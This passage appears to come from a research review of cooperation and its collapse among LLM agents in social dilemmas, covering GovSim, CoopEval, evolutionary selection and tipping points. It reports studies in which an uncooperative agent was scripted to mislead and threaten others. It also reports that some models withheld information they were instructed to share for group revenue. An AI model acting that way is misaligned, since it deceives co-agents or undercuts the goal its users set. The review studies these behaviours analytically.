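None of the experiments described here took a pair of agents that had cooperated for a long time and changed one thing. An experimenter could save the prompts of such a pair after 100 rounds, insert a single defection into the record, and run the rest of the match 100 times with the defection and 100 times without it. Publishing the cooperation rate for every round would show how often cooperation ends and how quickly.

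## Simulated populations of language-model agents

Unlike a fixed pair, a group of LLM agents can gain and lose members, and users may replace one kind of agent with another that earns more. Many experiments on such groups use a shared resource that the agents can exhaust, and researchers often measure cooperation by whether the resource lasts. However, the resource can run out while most agents are still limiting their use, and some groups exhaust it without ever having cooperated.

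### A lake that runs out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that much of the later work builds on. In its fishing scenario, five LLM agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and then discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

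If the stock is S and the agents catch H tons in total, next month's stock is 2(S − H) or 100, whichever is smaller. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 11.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start (tons) | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 |

In month 6 the agents try to catch 51 tons but find only 38. The gap between the stock and 102 tons, twice the monthly catch, doubles every month, so the stock falls by 2 tons in the first month and by 32 in the fifth. No agent changes its catch during those months, so the suddenness comes entirely from how the fish regrow.

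The agent that caught 11 tons a month catches about 63 tons in total, while 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120. Unlike a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can do this arithmetic has a selfish reason to hold back, at least while the end of the simulation is far off.

Cooperation can also collapse without exhausting the lake. If each of the five agents raises its monthly catch from 10 to 12 tons in month 11, 40 tons are still left after month 12, and the run counts as a success in GovSim.

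### How much of this is failed cooperation?

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three mathematically identical scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in eight runs. Four of the 13 models in the main results exhausted it in the first month of every run, before any cooperation had formed that could collapse. Their average catch was exactly 20 units per agent.

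Many of the other failures look like mistakes in calculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a harvest without group interaction, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Adding a sentence to the agents' memory that stated the largest catch the stock could sustain prolonged survival by an average of four months. Such a sentence should do little for agents that already understand the consequences and overfish anyway.

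Two replications support the finding that larger models do better. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishing scenario again, three times for each model and setting. Large models kept the fish stock from collapsing with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. The researchers also put DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the same group and report that a stronger model can lead a weaker one to behave similarly. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models with reasoning-oriented training outperformed general models of similar size.

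Most of these runs test whether cooperation forms. One experiment by Piatti and colleagues comes closer to testing whether it lasts. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable catch before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing about the earlier months. Only 33% of runs lasted 12 months, compared with 53% in the ordinary setting. With 15 runs in each setting, that is five successes instead of eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. In one published run, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival and reduced it after the others objected. This suggests that discussion can help cooperation survive a disturbance, as a forgiving strategy helps it survive a mistake.

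### One uncooperative member in a group of four

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied such disturbances more systematically by making one of four agents in GovSim uncooperative. Depending on the run, this agent took too much, misled the others, threatened them, punished them, moved early to secure a larger share, or hoarded out of fear of scarcity. A separate language model planned the agent's behaviour before each run and revised the plan every simulated month.

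According to the paper's summary, cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds without any overuse, while uncooperative behaviour could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. The claim about cooperative groups is true of only two of the six models. The table gives the average number of months the resource lasted and the share of catches above the sustainable limit. The figures for groups with an uncooperative member are averages over all types of behaviour.

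| Model | Months, all cooperative | Months, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

With the two GPT models, results differed clearly between groups that cooperated fully and the same groups with one disruptive member. Mistral-7B groups exhausted the resource in the first month with or without the disruptive member. The paper doesn't state how many runs each figure is based on, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

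These results don't show whether the other three agents stopped cooperating. Suppose three agents each take 12.5 units, a quarter of what a full lake can supply, while the fourth takes 25. The stock falls from 100 to 75 and then to 25, and the resource runs out in month three. The three could prevent this by cutting their catches to 8.3 units each, but they would then be giving up part of their share to the fourth. If they retaliate by catching more, they destroy the resource sooner. Unlike players in a two-person prisoner's dilemma, they cannot punish only the defector.

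The overuse figures roughly indicate what the other three agents did. The uncooperative agent makes a quarter of the catches, so at most 25% of all catches can be its overuse. GPT-5-mini's 17% could therefore come entirely from that agent. With Llama-3.3-70B, at least 69% of the other agents' catches must also have been above the limit, twice the rate in its cooperative groups. Those agents might have responded to the uncooperative agent by taking more themselves. But the limit falls as the stock shrinks, so an agent that kept its catch the same would also start to exceed it. Researchers would need each agent's monthly catches to tell these explanations apart.

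How long resources lasted depended heavily on how the uncooperative agent behaved. They ran out soonest when it took as much as possible from the start, lasted longer when it relied on deception, and lasted longest when it was a punisher, which held back until another agent took too much. The punisher resembles a grim-trigger player, and its threat is harmless only as long as nobody else takes too much, even by mistake.

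### When agents write the rules

Human communities often protect shared resources with rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let LLM agents do the same in a version of GovSim. Five agents could propose laws written as short programs, for example to limit catches, fine or expel members, or redistribute savings. A program tested each proposal, and it became law if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed 7 units a month and dropped out permanently if neither its catch nor its savings covered them.

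Rehm compared groups with and without this power in three environments, using eight models and five runs per model. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211, compared with 0.035 before correction). The paper's measure of overshoot barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.8%, so it isn't clear that the agents restrained themselves more.

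In the harshest environment, self-government made no significant difference, with success rates of 0% without it and 2.5% with it. The lake's capacity there fell to 56 units, which can supply 28 a month indefinitely. That is enough for four agents, but five need 35. If all five take what they need from a full lake, the stock drops from 56 to 42 and then to 14, which is too little for the third month. Without savings, someone starves or the lake is lost even if all five cooperate perfectly, so a collapse in this environment isn't evidence of defection.

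The agents proposed laws that would have reduced the group but rarely passed them. Across all three environments, they approved only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose test results showed who would be expelled, compared with 35% of catch limits. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised the success rate in the harshest environment from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly by letting all five agents survive on redistributed savings. Extended reasoning also raised the rate to 27.5%, but all of those successes involved removing members.

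Agents' votes on a law depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a controlled replay, Rehm gave agents two versions of the same expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. A group can therefore agree on a rule without agreeing on what to do when it first applies to a member.

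### When users copy what pays

The agents in these groups kept the same model and instructions throughout a run. In practice, users can switch to whatever earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this switching with 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini first described strategies in words and then translated them into code. Some prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, which puts the group's welfare first, and others for a "Selfish" one. The resulting programs then played three games of 20 rounds each, in which they could see how many players had cooperated but not which ones:

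- a public goods game, in which contributions double
- a collective risk game, in which everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute keep 1 point
- a common pool game, in which each player extracts either a small or a large amount from a stock that regrows.

In each generation, users played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. A user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest possible payoff 73% of the time, and the rate was closer to 50% when the difference in payoffs was smaller. Users rarely changed their model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the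 lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In all three games, larger groups ended up more selfish and much worse off. Random copying and mutation alone would have left about half the users Collective. In groups of four, selection therefore favoured Collective strategies only slightly in the common pool game and worked against them in the other two.

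The payoffs of the public goods game explain why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 2 points divided by the size of the group, so contributing loses 0.5 points a round in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of four is all Collective, and its members earn enough to attract imitators. The chance that a group of 64 is all Collective is practically zero.

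Willis and colleagues also varied the mix of Collective and Selfish strategies directly, without any copying. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies fell sharply when the share of Collective strategies was around 40%. Many Collective strategies apparently cooperate only while enough others do, so each one that stops can lead others to stop. Groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all of them were Selfish. If users slowly became more selfish, cooperation could therefore collapse suddenly with some models and hardly decline with others.

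In the common pool game, the resource itself creates another threshold. Let c be the share of players who extract the small amount in every round. When the stock is low, each round multiplies it by about 1.5c, so it eventually dies out if c is below two thirds. If c is higher, the stock in a long game settles at a fraction (3c − 2)/c² of its capacity.

| Share of players holding back | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 67% or less |
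|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in a long game | 100% | 86% | 63% | 20% | 0% |

A drop in cooperation from 80% to 70% thus removes two thirds of the remaining stock. Welfare can fall much faster than cooperation, so a steep drop in payoffs is poor evidence that agents changed their behaviour suddenly.

Willis and colleagues say their analysis shows where selection leads but not how long a real population would take to get there. The averages over the last 100 generations also don't show whether selfish strategies spread gradually or suddenly.

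### Why another study found more cooperation

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) seems at first to contradict these results. He also had language models write strategies, but these played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches of 1,000 rounds. He labelled each strategy's attitude as aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and populations of 12 agents evolved until only one attitude remained. He used four models and three styles of prompt, and ran each of the 12 combinations 500 times under each set of conditions.

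When populations started with four agents of each attitude and the agents made no mistakes, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the third expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, the range rose to between 14% and 40%.

The study's most alarming figure, aggressive agents taking over in 77% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, comes from populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and in which agents made mistakes. With that starting mix, aggressive agents would take over 67% of the time by chance. When agents made no mistakes, aggressive ones took over less often than that in all 12 combinations, so selection worked against the aggressive majority.

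Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, so the model alone can't explain their opposite results. In the paired games, with the model's default prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs that started balanced and had no mistakes. In the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues simulated, the model's Selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. But the comparison isn't exact, because the "Aggressive" and "Selfish" prompts aren't the same.

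The opportunity to retaliate can probably explain the disagreement. Cooperative strategies quickly stopped cooperating with GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, which averaged 1.08 points a round against them, while cooperative strategies earned 3 points with one another. In an anonymous group of 64, a player who retaliates hurts 63 others, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection process or the population size explains the disagreement, and nobody appears to have varied them one at a time.

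The 500 runs per condition also make the paired results look more certain than they are. All the runs draw on the same 25 strategies for each attitude, so they don't measure how much the outcome would change if the model wrote a new set.

### Four ways to support cooperation

If the structure of the game matters this much, changing it may work better than changing the agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to change the game. They told six models to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game.

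In the simplest change, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, with a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round, and saw a record of the last three rounds. In the reputation setup, each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Under mediation, agents could delegate their choice to a program with published rules. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never the worse choice. If the partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting, which earns more than cooperating.

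Contracts change the payoffs directly. If a player who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points, the defector earns 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% when everyone defects to 100% when everyone cooperates. The middle column is for a population with equal shares of all six models. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who move to models that earn more.

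| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Equilibrium theory alone can't explain the large differences in the middle column, because repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation.

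Selection had the opposite effect from the one Willis and colleagues found, because the game was different. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, models that cooperated lost out and welfare fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled cooperation well earned the most, and users moved towards them. But the simulation had no mutation or random drift and included only six models, whose behaviour was fixed, so the near-perfect scores don't show that cooperation would last.

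### What happens when partners change

In *Reputation as a solution to cooperation collapse in LLM-based MASs* (January 2026), Ren, Fu and colleagues proposed reputation as a remedy for collapse in multi-agent systems (MASs). An agent's record can follow it from one partner to the next, so a defector can't escape punishment by changing partners. In CoopEval, however, reputation was the least effective of the four mechanisms, and giving agents more information made it slightly worse.

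The agents' behaviour suggests why. Under reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. An agent that punishes a defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it in turn. Earlier partners' records should reveal which defections were punishments, but the models made poor use of them. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward.

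Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates drastically when partners vary. They base this on the difference between 59% with a fixed partner and 23% to 32% with a new partner every round. Agents in the reputation condition never had a lasting partner, so this difference does not show established cooperation collapsing. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, several models failed to cooperate in at least half of their first rounds. With a continuation probability of 0.8, games lasted only five rounds on average, which left little time for cooperation to form and then break down.

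An experiment on changing partners would let two agents cooperate for a long time, replace one of them, and compare the result with pairs that stayed together. CoopEval's design could accommodate this test by giving the old record to half of the replacements and withholding it from the rest.

### Does better reasoning make groups less cooperative?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues cite this as part of a wider finding that the training behind reasoning models makes them less cooperative. But in their own single-round games, recent models without reasoning also defected almost every time, which complicates that finding. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, was the only one that cooperated about half the time in most of these games.

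In GovSim, reasoning seems to help. The reasoning models that van Erven and colleagues tested managed the shared resource better than general models of similar size, and extended reasoning raised the success rate in Rehm's harshest environment. These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly makes agents better at working out what serves them. An agent does best by contributing nothing in a single public goods game, but when the fish in a lake double every month, it usually does best by leaving enough of them, since five agents that each take 12 tons a month end up with 32 tons apiece instead of 120.

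More capable agents may therefore cooperate more reliably when restraint benefits them and stop cooperating sooner when it no longer does. If so, cooperation among them is most at risk when the incentives change, for instance when a large group replaces a small one or when partners start to change every round. None of these studies changed the incentives for a group that was already cooperating.

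### Evidence from deployed agents

There appears to be no published case of agents in real use that cooperated for some time and then stopped. The closest example in this literature involves crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect training data. Willis and colleagues cite a report that crawlers competing to download material from small code-hosting sites sent so many requests that some sites went down. The crawlers overused a shared resource, but the account gives no evidence that they had ever limited their requests.

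Willis and colleagues also describe a setting in which a real collapse could occur. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that slows down when total demand is too high. Each assistant can send requests freely or limit itself, and the assistants can't identify or talk to one another. The operator would notice the slowdown but couldn't tell from total traffic alone whether assistants had stopped limiting themselves or there were simply more of them. The operator could distinguish these cases with a log of requests per assistant that starts well before the slowdown.

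## Tests of prediction: what the models forecast correctly and where they fail

Most experiments with LLM agents measured how often the agents cooperate, and few tested a forecast made beforehand. A model can forecast five things about collapse: whether it can happen at all, under which conditions, how probable it is, when it will happen, and which agent will start it. A model can do well on one of these and be useless on another, as in the earlier example of two grim-trigger players who each defect by accident in 1% of rounds.

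| Target | Forecast for this pair |
|---|---|
| Can cooperation collapse? | Yes, one slip ends it |
| Under which conditions? | At any error rate above zero |
| How probable is it? | 2% in each round, 87% within 100 rounds |
| When will it happen? | At a random time, after 50 rounds on average |
| Which agent starts it? | Either one, with equal chances |

All five answers are correct, but the last two are of little help to someone watching a single pair. The third answer is a probability, so checking it takes many runs. One pair isn't enough, since about one pair in eight will still be cooperating after 100 rounds.

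### A learning model that predicts human cooperation

The strongest evidence of successful prediction concerns people. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected data from 161 laboratory sessions in which 2,612 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no known last round. They tried to predict each session's cooperation rate without using any data on how its participants had played.

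Equilibrium theory correctly ranks the groups of sessions by cooperation rate. People cooperated 10.5% of the time where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, 18.6% where cooperation was an equilibrium but failed the strategic-risk criterion, and 53.6% where δ was above the criterion. But cooperation rates vary widely among the 113 sessions in the last group.

To explain these differences, the model adds learning. A player cooperates in the first round of a match with probability

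1/(1 + exp[−(α + βm + e)]),

where m is the margin by which δ exceeds the strategic-risk criterion and e stands for the player's experience. After each match, e rises in proportion to the player's total payoff if the player opened with cooperation, and falls in the same proportion if the player opened with defection. With a margin of zero, a beginner cooperates with a probability of 43%. This rises to 66% after a five-round match of mutual cooperation. It falls to 31% if the player instead exploits the partner in round one and both then defect for four rounds (in a game where exploitation pays three times as much as mutual cooperation). After the first round, everyone follows the same fixed probabilities, which depend only on the previous round.

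The next table gives each method's root-mean-square error in percentage points. For the second row, the researchers left out all the games with a similar margin and predicted them from the rest. For the third, they fitted the methods to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others.

| What they predicted | Learning model | Best machine-learning method | Margin m alone | Average of the other sessions |
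|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 12 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| New kinds of game | 13 | 15 | 16 | 30 |
| Later play | 15 | 16 | 17 | 26 |

A model with six parameters thus predicts at least as well as general-purpose machine learning, and it remains more accurate when the game changes. The second row matters most for forecasting what agents will do under new conditions.

The model is much less accurate about how cooperation ends within a match. Its fitted probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation is 99.5%, which implies that a cooperating pair breaks down in about 1% of rounds. People actually cooperated after mutual cooperation only 96.6% of the time, so pairs broke down in 3.4% to 6.8% of rounds, depending on how often both players defected at once. That is at least three times the model's rate. The model also understates how often people cooperate after mutual defection (1.2%,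 compared with 5.2% in the data), and the two errors probably offset each other in the average cooperation rate.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also simulated groups of 14 players for 10,000 matches to see how much chance matters. With a margin of −0.32, 90% of the groups ended with cooperation rates between 0% and 4%. With a margin of 0.36, the range was 54% to 100%, but with a margin of 0.11, it was 0% to 79%. Even a forecaster who knew the game and the learning rule exactly couldn't say whether such a group would end up cooperating. Larger groups narrowed the range, to 15–64% with 100 players. The experiments were too short to check these figures directly, because 90% of the sessions had between 6 and 65 matches. But the model reproduces the spread between real sessions fairly well. With margins between 0 and 0.15, the middle 90% of cooperation rates ran from 15% to 70% in the experiments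 and from 21% to 65% in the simulations.

The simulated players all use the same learning rule and differ only in their luck with partners, so no distinct type of player starts a breakdown in the model. Allowing for two types of player hardly improved predictions of average cooperation, though including different types helped somewhat to predict an individual's next move.

The model may not apply to LLM agents. Learning accounts for about 88% of the variation the model predicts between games by the end of a session, and an agent that keeps no record of earlier matches cannot learn from them.

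### Critical mass in populations of language models

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a model with LLM agents in a game about conventions. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a list and succeed if they pick the same one. They see a record of their recent interactions. Once everyone uses the same word, no agent gains by changing alone. The researchers then add committed agents, which always use a different word. The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

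The critical mass can vary a good deal from run to run in small populations, but it settled at a stable value as populations grew. A mean-field model reproduced that value. The model groups agents by what they remember and calculates how many, on average, move from one memory to another after each interaction. These averages are more reliable in a large population, where a few odd choices matter less.

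The critical mass also depended on which two words were competing and on the language model. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. In one case, the population abandoned a word even though no agents were committed to the alternative, and no committed group could bring it back.

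The payoffs are the same whichever word the agents agree on, so they can't explain these differences. The mean-field model predicts the thresholds correctly because it includes the probability of each response in each memory state, and these probabilities differ between language models. This supports the claim that someone who has measured how individual agents respond can calculate the conditions under which a large population will tip. The results don't show that anyone could calculate the threshold from the rules of the game alone.

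They also don't apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that abandons a convention alone loses, whereas a lone defector in a single round gains, so defection needs no critical mass. The choice between grim trigger and always-defect in a repeated game is more like a choice between conventions, since each strategy is the best reply to itself when δ is high enough. By the earlier formula for p*, agents that respond only to payoffs should give up grim trigger once committed defectors make up half their partners if δ is 0.6, or 94% if δ is 0.9. Nobody appears to have measured these thresholds in LLM populations, and the results on conventions suggest that they could be far from the calculated values.

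### Multiplying every payoff

Game theory predicts that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number will not change the thresholds for δ or Stewart and Plotkin's conditions for robust strategies. It rarely predicts that a change will have exactly no effect. The speed and direction of evolution in a finite population can still change. Under Stewart and Plotkin's copying rule, making payoffs ten times as large has the same effect as making selection ten times as strong.

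In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the zero-effect prediction on five commercial models. Each model played 2,000 ten-round matches against itself, with payoffs multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompts were in five languages and described each agent as either cooperative or selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
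|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The prediction failed for all five models, but their responses differed. Grok and GPT cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less, so an average over the five models doesn't describe any of them.

Han and colleagues also compared this average with an evolutionary model of four strategies in a population of 100. In the model, always-defect spreads as payoffs grow, until it takes over almost the whole population. Its share rose with payoffs in all 80 parameter settings they tried. In the pooled LLM data, the share of agents whose play resembled always-defect fell instead, mainly because of GPT and Grok. Han and colleagues don't treat this gap as a test of evolutionary theory. That caution is justified,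 because the model concerns which strategies get copied, and the experiment involved no copying. To test the theory, an experimenter would have to let users switch between agents at each payoff scale.

The evidence that the zero-effect prediction fails is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. Han and colleagues suggest that the story and persona in the prompt don't scale with the payoffs, that models process fractions differently, that the companies trained their models differently, or that the models imitate human reactions to high stakes in distorted form.

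Some of the models may also have misinterpreted the payoffs, which the prompts present as penalties. Each agent gets 6 if both choose Option A and 2 if both choose Option B. If they choose differently, the agent that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore defection. Huynh and colleagues used the same numbers, so they were probably right to count A as defection. A model that took the numbers for rewards would still see a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed, so it would choose A when told to be cooperative and B when told to be selfish. Qwen and Grok leaned this way at every scale, and all five models did at the two smallest. At those two scales, Qwen's measured cooperation was 91 percentage points lower when it was described as cooperative than when it was described as selfish. The Chinese and Arabic prompts even included an instruction to maximise a reward.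 Part of the apparent change in cooperation may therefore be a change in how the models interpreted the numbers.

In all five models, unlike in tit-for-tat, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. This matters for collapse because an agent that tends to repeat itself may ignore a single slip by its partner but, once it has started to defect, may be slow to respond when its partner cooperates again.

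### Agents that withhold free help

In every model described so far, an agent gains something by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that gain in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks free of charge. Senders kept their own copy and earned nothing from sending. Each agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

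A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completed 204 tasks on average. The table compares five of the eight models with this maximum, first when they made all the decisions and then when the system handled the requests or the answers for them.

| Model | All decisions by agents | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
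| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 did almost perfectly when the system answered every request, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. But the group produced very little when o3 only had to answer requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information they could have shared.

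Incentive models don't explain this behaviour. A selfish agent has no reason to send or to withhold in a single exchange, but over 20 rounds it has some reason to send, because it will need help itself. An agent that follows its instructions should always send. Backward induction from the last round gives no reason to withhold, because an agent loses nothing by sending in any round.

However, the evidence for deliberate withholding isn't equally good for all three models. In the ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, yet its group completed only a third as many tasks once requests were automated. Unwillingness to help can't easily explain both results. The automated system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so it may have overwhelmed the agents.

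A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that had withheld information, as incentive theory would predict. Explicit instructions for each step roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task. No period of full cooperation preceded these failures, so they aren't collapses, but they do show that low cooperation alone isn't enough to infer that agents had a reason to defect.

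### The right group average from the wrong individuals

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared LLM agents with people in a networked prisoner's dilemma. They put an agent at each position in the networks from a large human experiment. One network was a regular lattice with four neighbours per position, and in the other, each position had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a further condition, the links changed every round. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

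Among people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. Agents based on Llama 4 produced a similar curve. But the researchers had picked Llama 4 from nine models because its curve on the fixed lattice was closest to the human one, so the match on that lattice isn't a successful forecast. The other three conditions are a fairer test. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

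| Network | People, average | LLM agents, average | People, spread | LLM agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Varied | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing links | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Varied, changing links | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages are within ten points of each other, but in three of the four conditions the LLM agents were far more alike than people were. They also responded differently to their neighbours. On the fixed lattice, the chance that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Making 20% of the agents choose at random reduced some of these differences but didn't remove them.

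A group's average cooperation rate can hide the differences between members that matter most for a collapse. Suppose that 40% of one group's members always cooperate and the rest never do, while in another group each member cooperates at random 40% of the time. The averages are equal, but only the first group has steadfast cooperators like those that prevented unravelling in the simulations by Mao and colleagues. A model that matches only the average could badly mispredict how either group would respond to a new defector.

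The same problem arises between two models of one group. Vasellini and colleagues had built a simulation of the ancient Aksum civilization with some twenty rules, in which agents move across a map, collect food, reproduce and play public goods games that make the land more fertile. The population peaked at about 3,200 with these games and 2,400 without them, and settled at about 2,100 in both cases. In Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone (2026), in *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons*, the same pattern comes out of three equations. Leaving out a rule that prevents negative numbers, the first two are

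A′ = r_A A(1 − N/K) and B′ = r_B B(1 − N/K),

where A and B are the numbers of cooperators and defectors, N is their sum and K is the population that the land can support. The third equation raises K while at least half the population cooperates and otherwise lowers it towards a minimum.

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the ratio A/B is multiplied by r_A/r_B at every step. Vasellini and colleagues set this factor to 0.955 because cooperating puts an agent at a disadvantage. Starting from 63 cooperators for every defector, the cooperators lose their majority after 90 steps, whatever happens to the land. K has grown by 30% by then and takes another 200 steps to fall back. The share of cooperators declines gradually, taking about 95 steps to drop from 90% to 10%.

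The researchers did not fit any parameters to the simulation, but they compared only the general shape of the curves, and they already knew what shape they were looking for. The two models also differ in what happens to cooperators. In the equations they die out, while in the simulation about 40% of the agents remain cooperators, because mutation restores them and they are at no disadvantage outside the areas where games take place. If cooperation became advantageous again, it could recover quickly in the simulation, but in the equations there would be almost no cooperators left to multiply. An observer with data only on population size couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

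### Chaos and the limits of equilibrium

More detailed data could distinguish those two models, but it would do little to extend forecasts of a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow exponentially. If an error in the starting point grows tenfold every 100 rounds, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 300 rounds.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied chaotic learning in rock-paper-scissors. According to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they argued that players with limited rationality may never reach the equilibrium, so what matters is the path their learning takes. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011; journal version 2013), Galla and Farmer generated two-player games with random payoffs and found that learners settled at a fixed point, cycled or behaved chaotically, depending on the conditions. *Towards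 a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos is possible even when each player has only two moves.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated the range of conditions under which learning settles down in complicated games, and found that it shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. They suggest that chaos may be normal in complicated games with many players.

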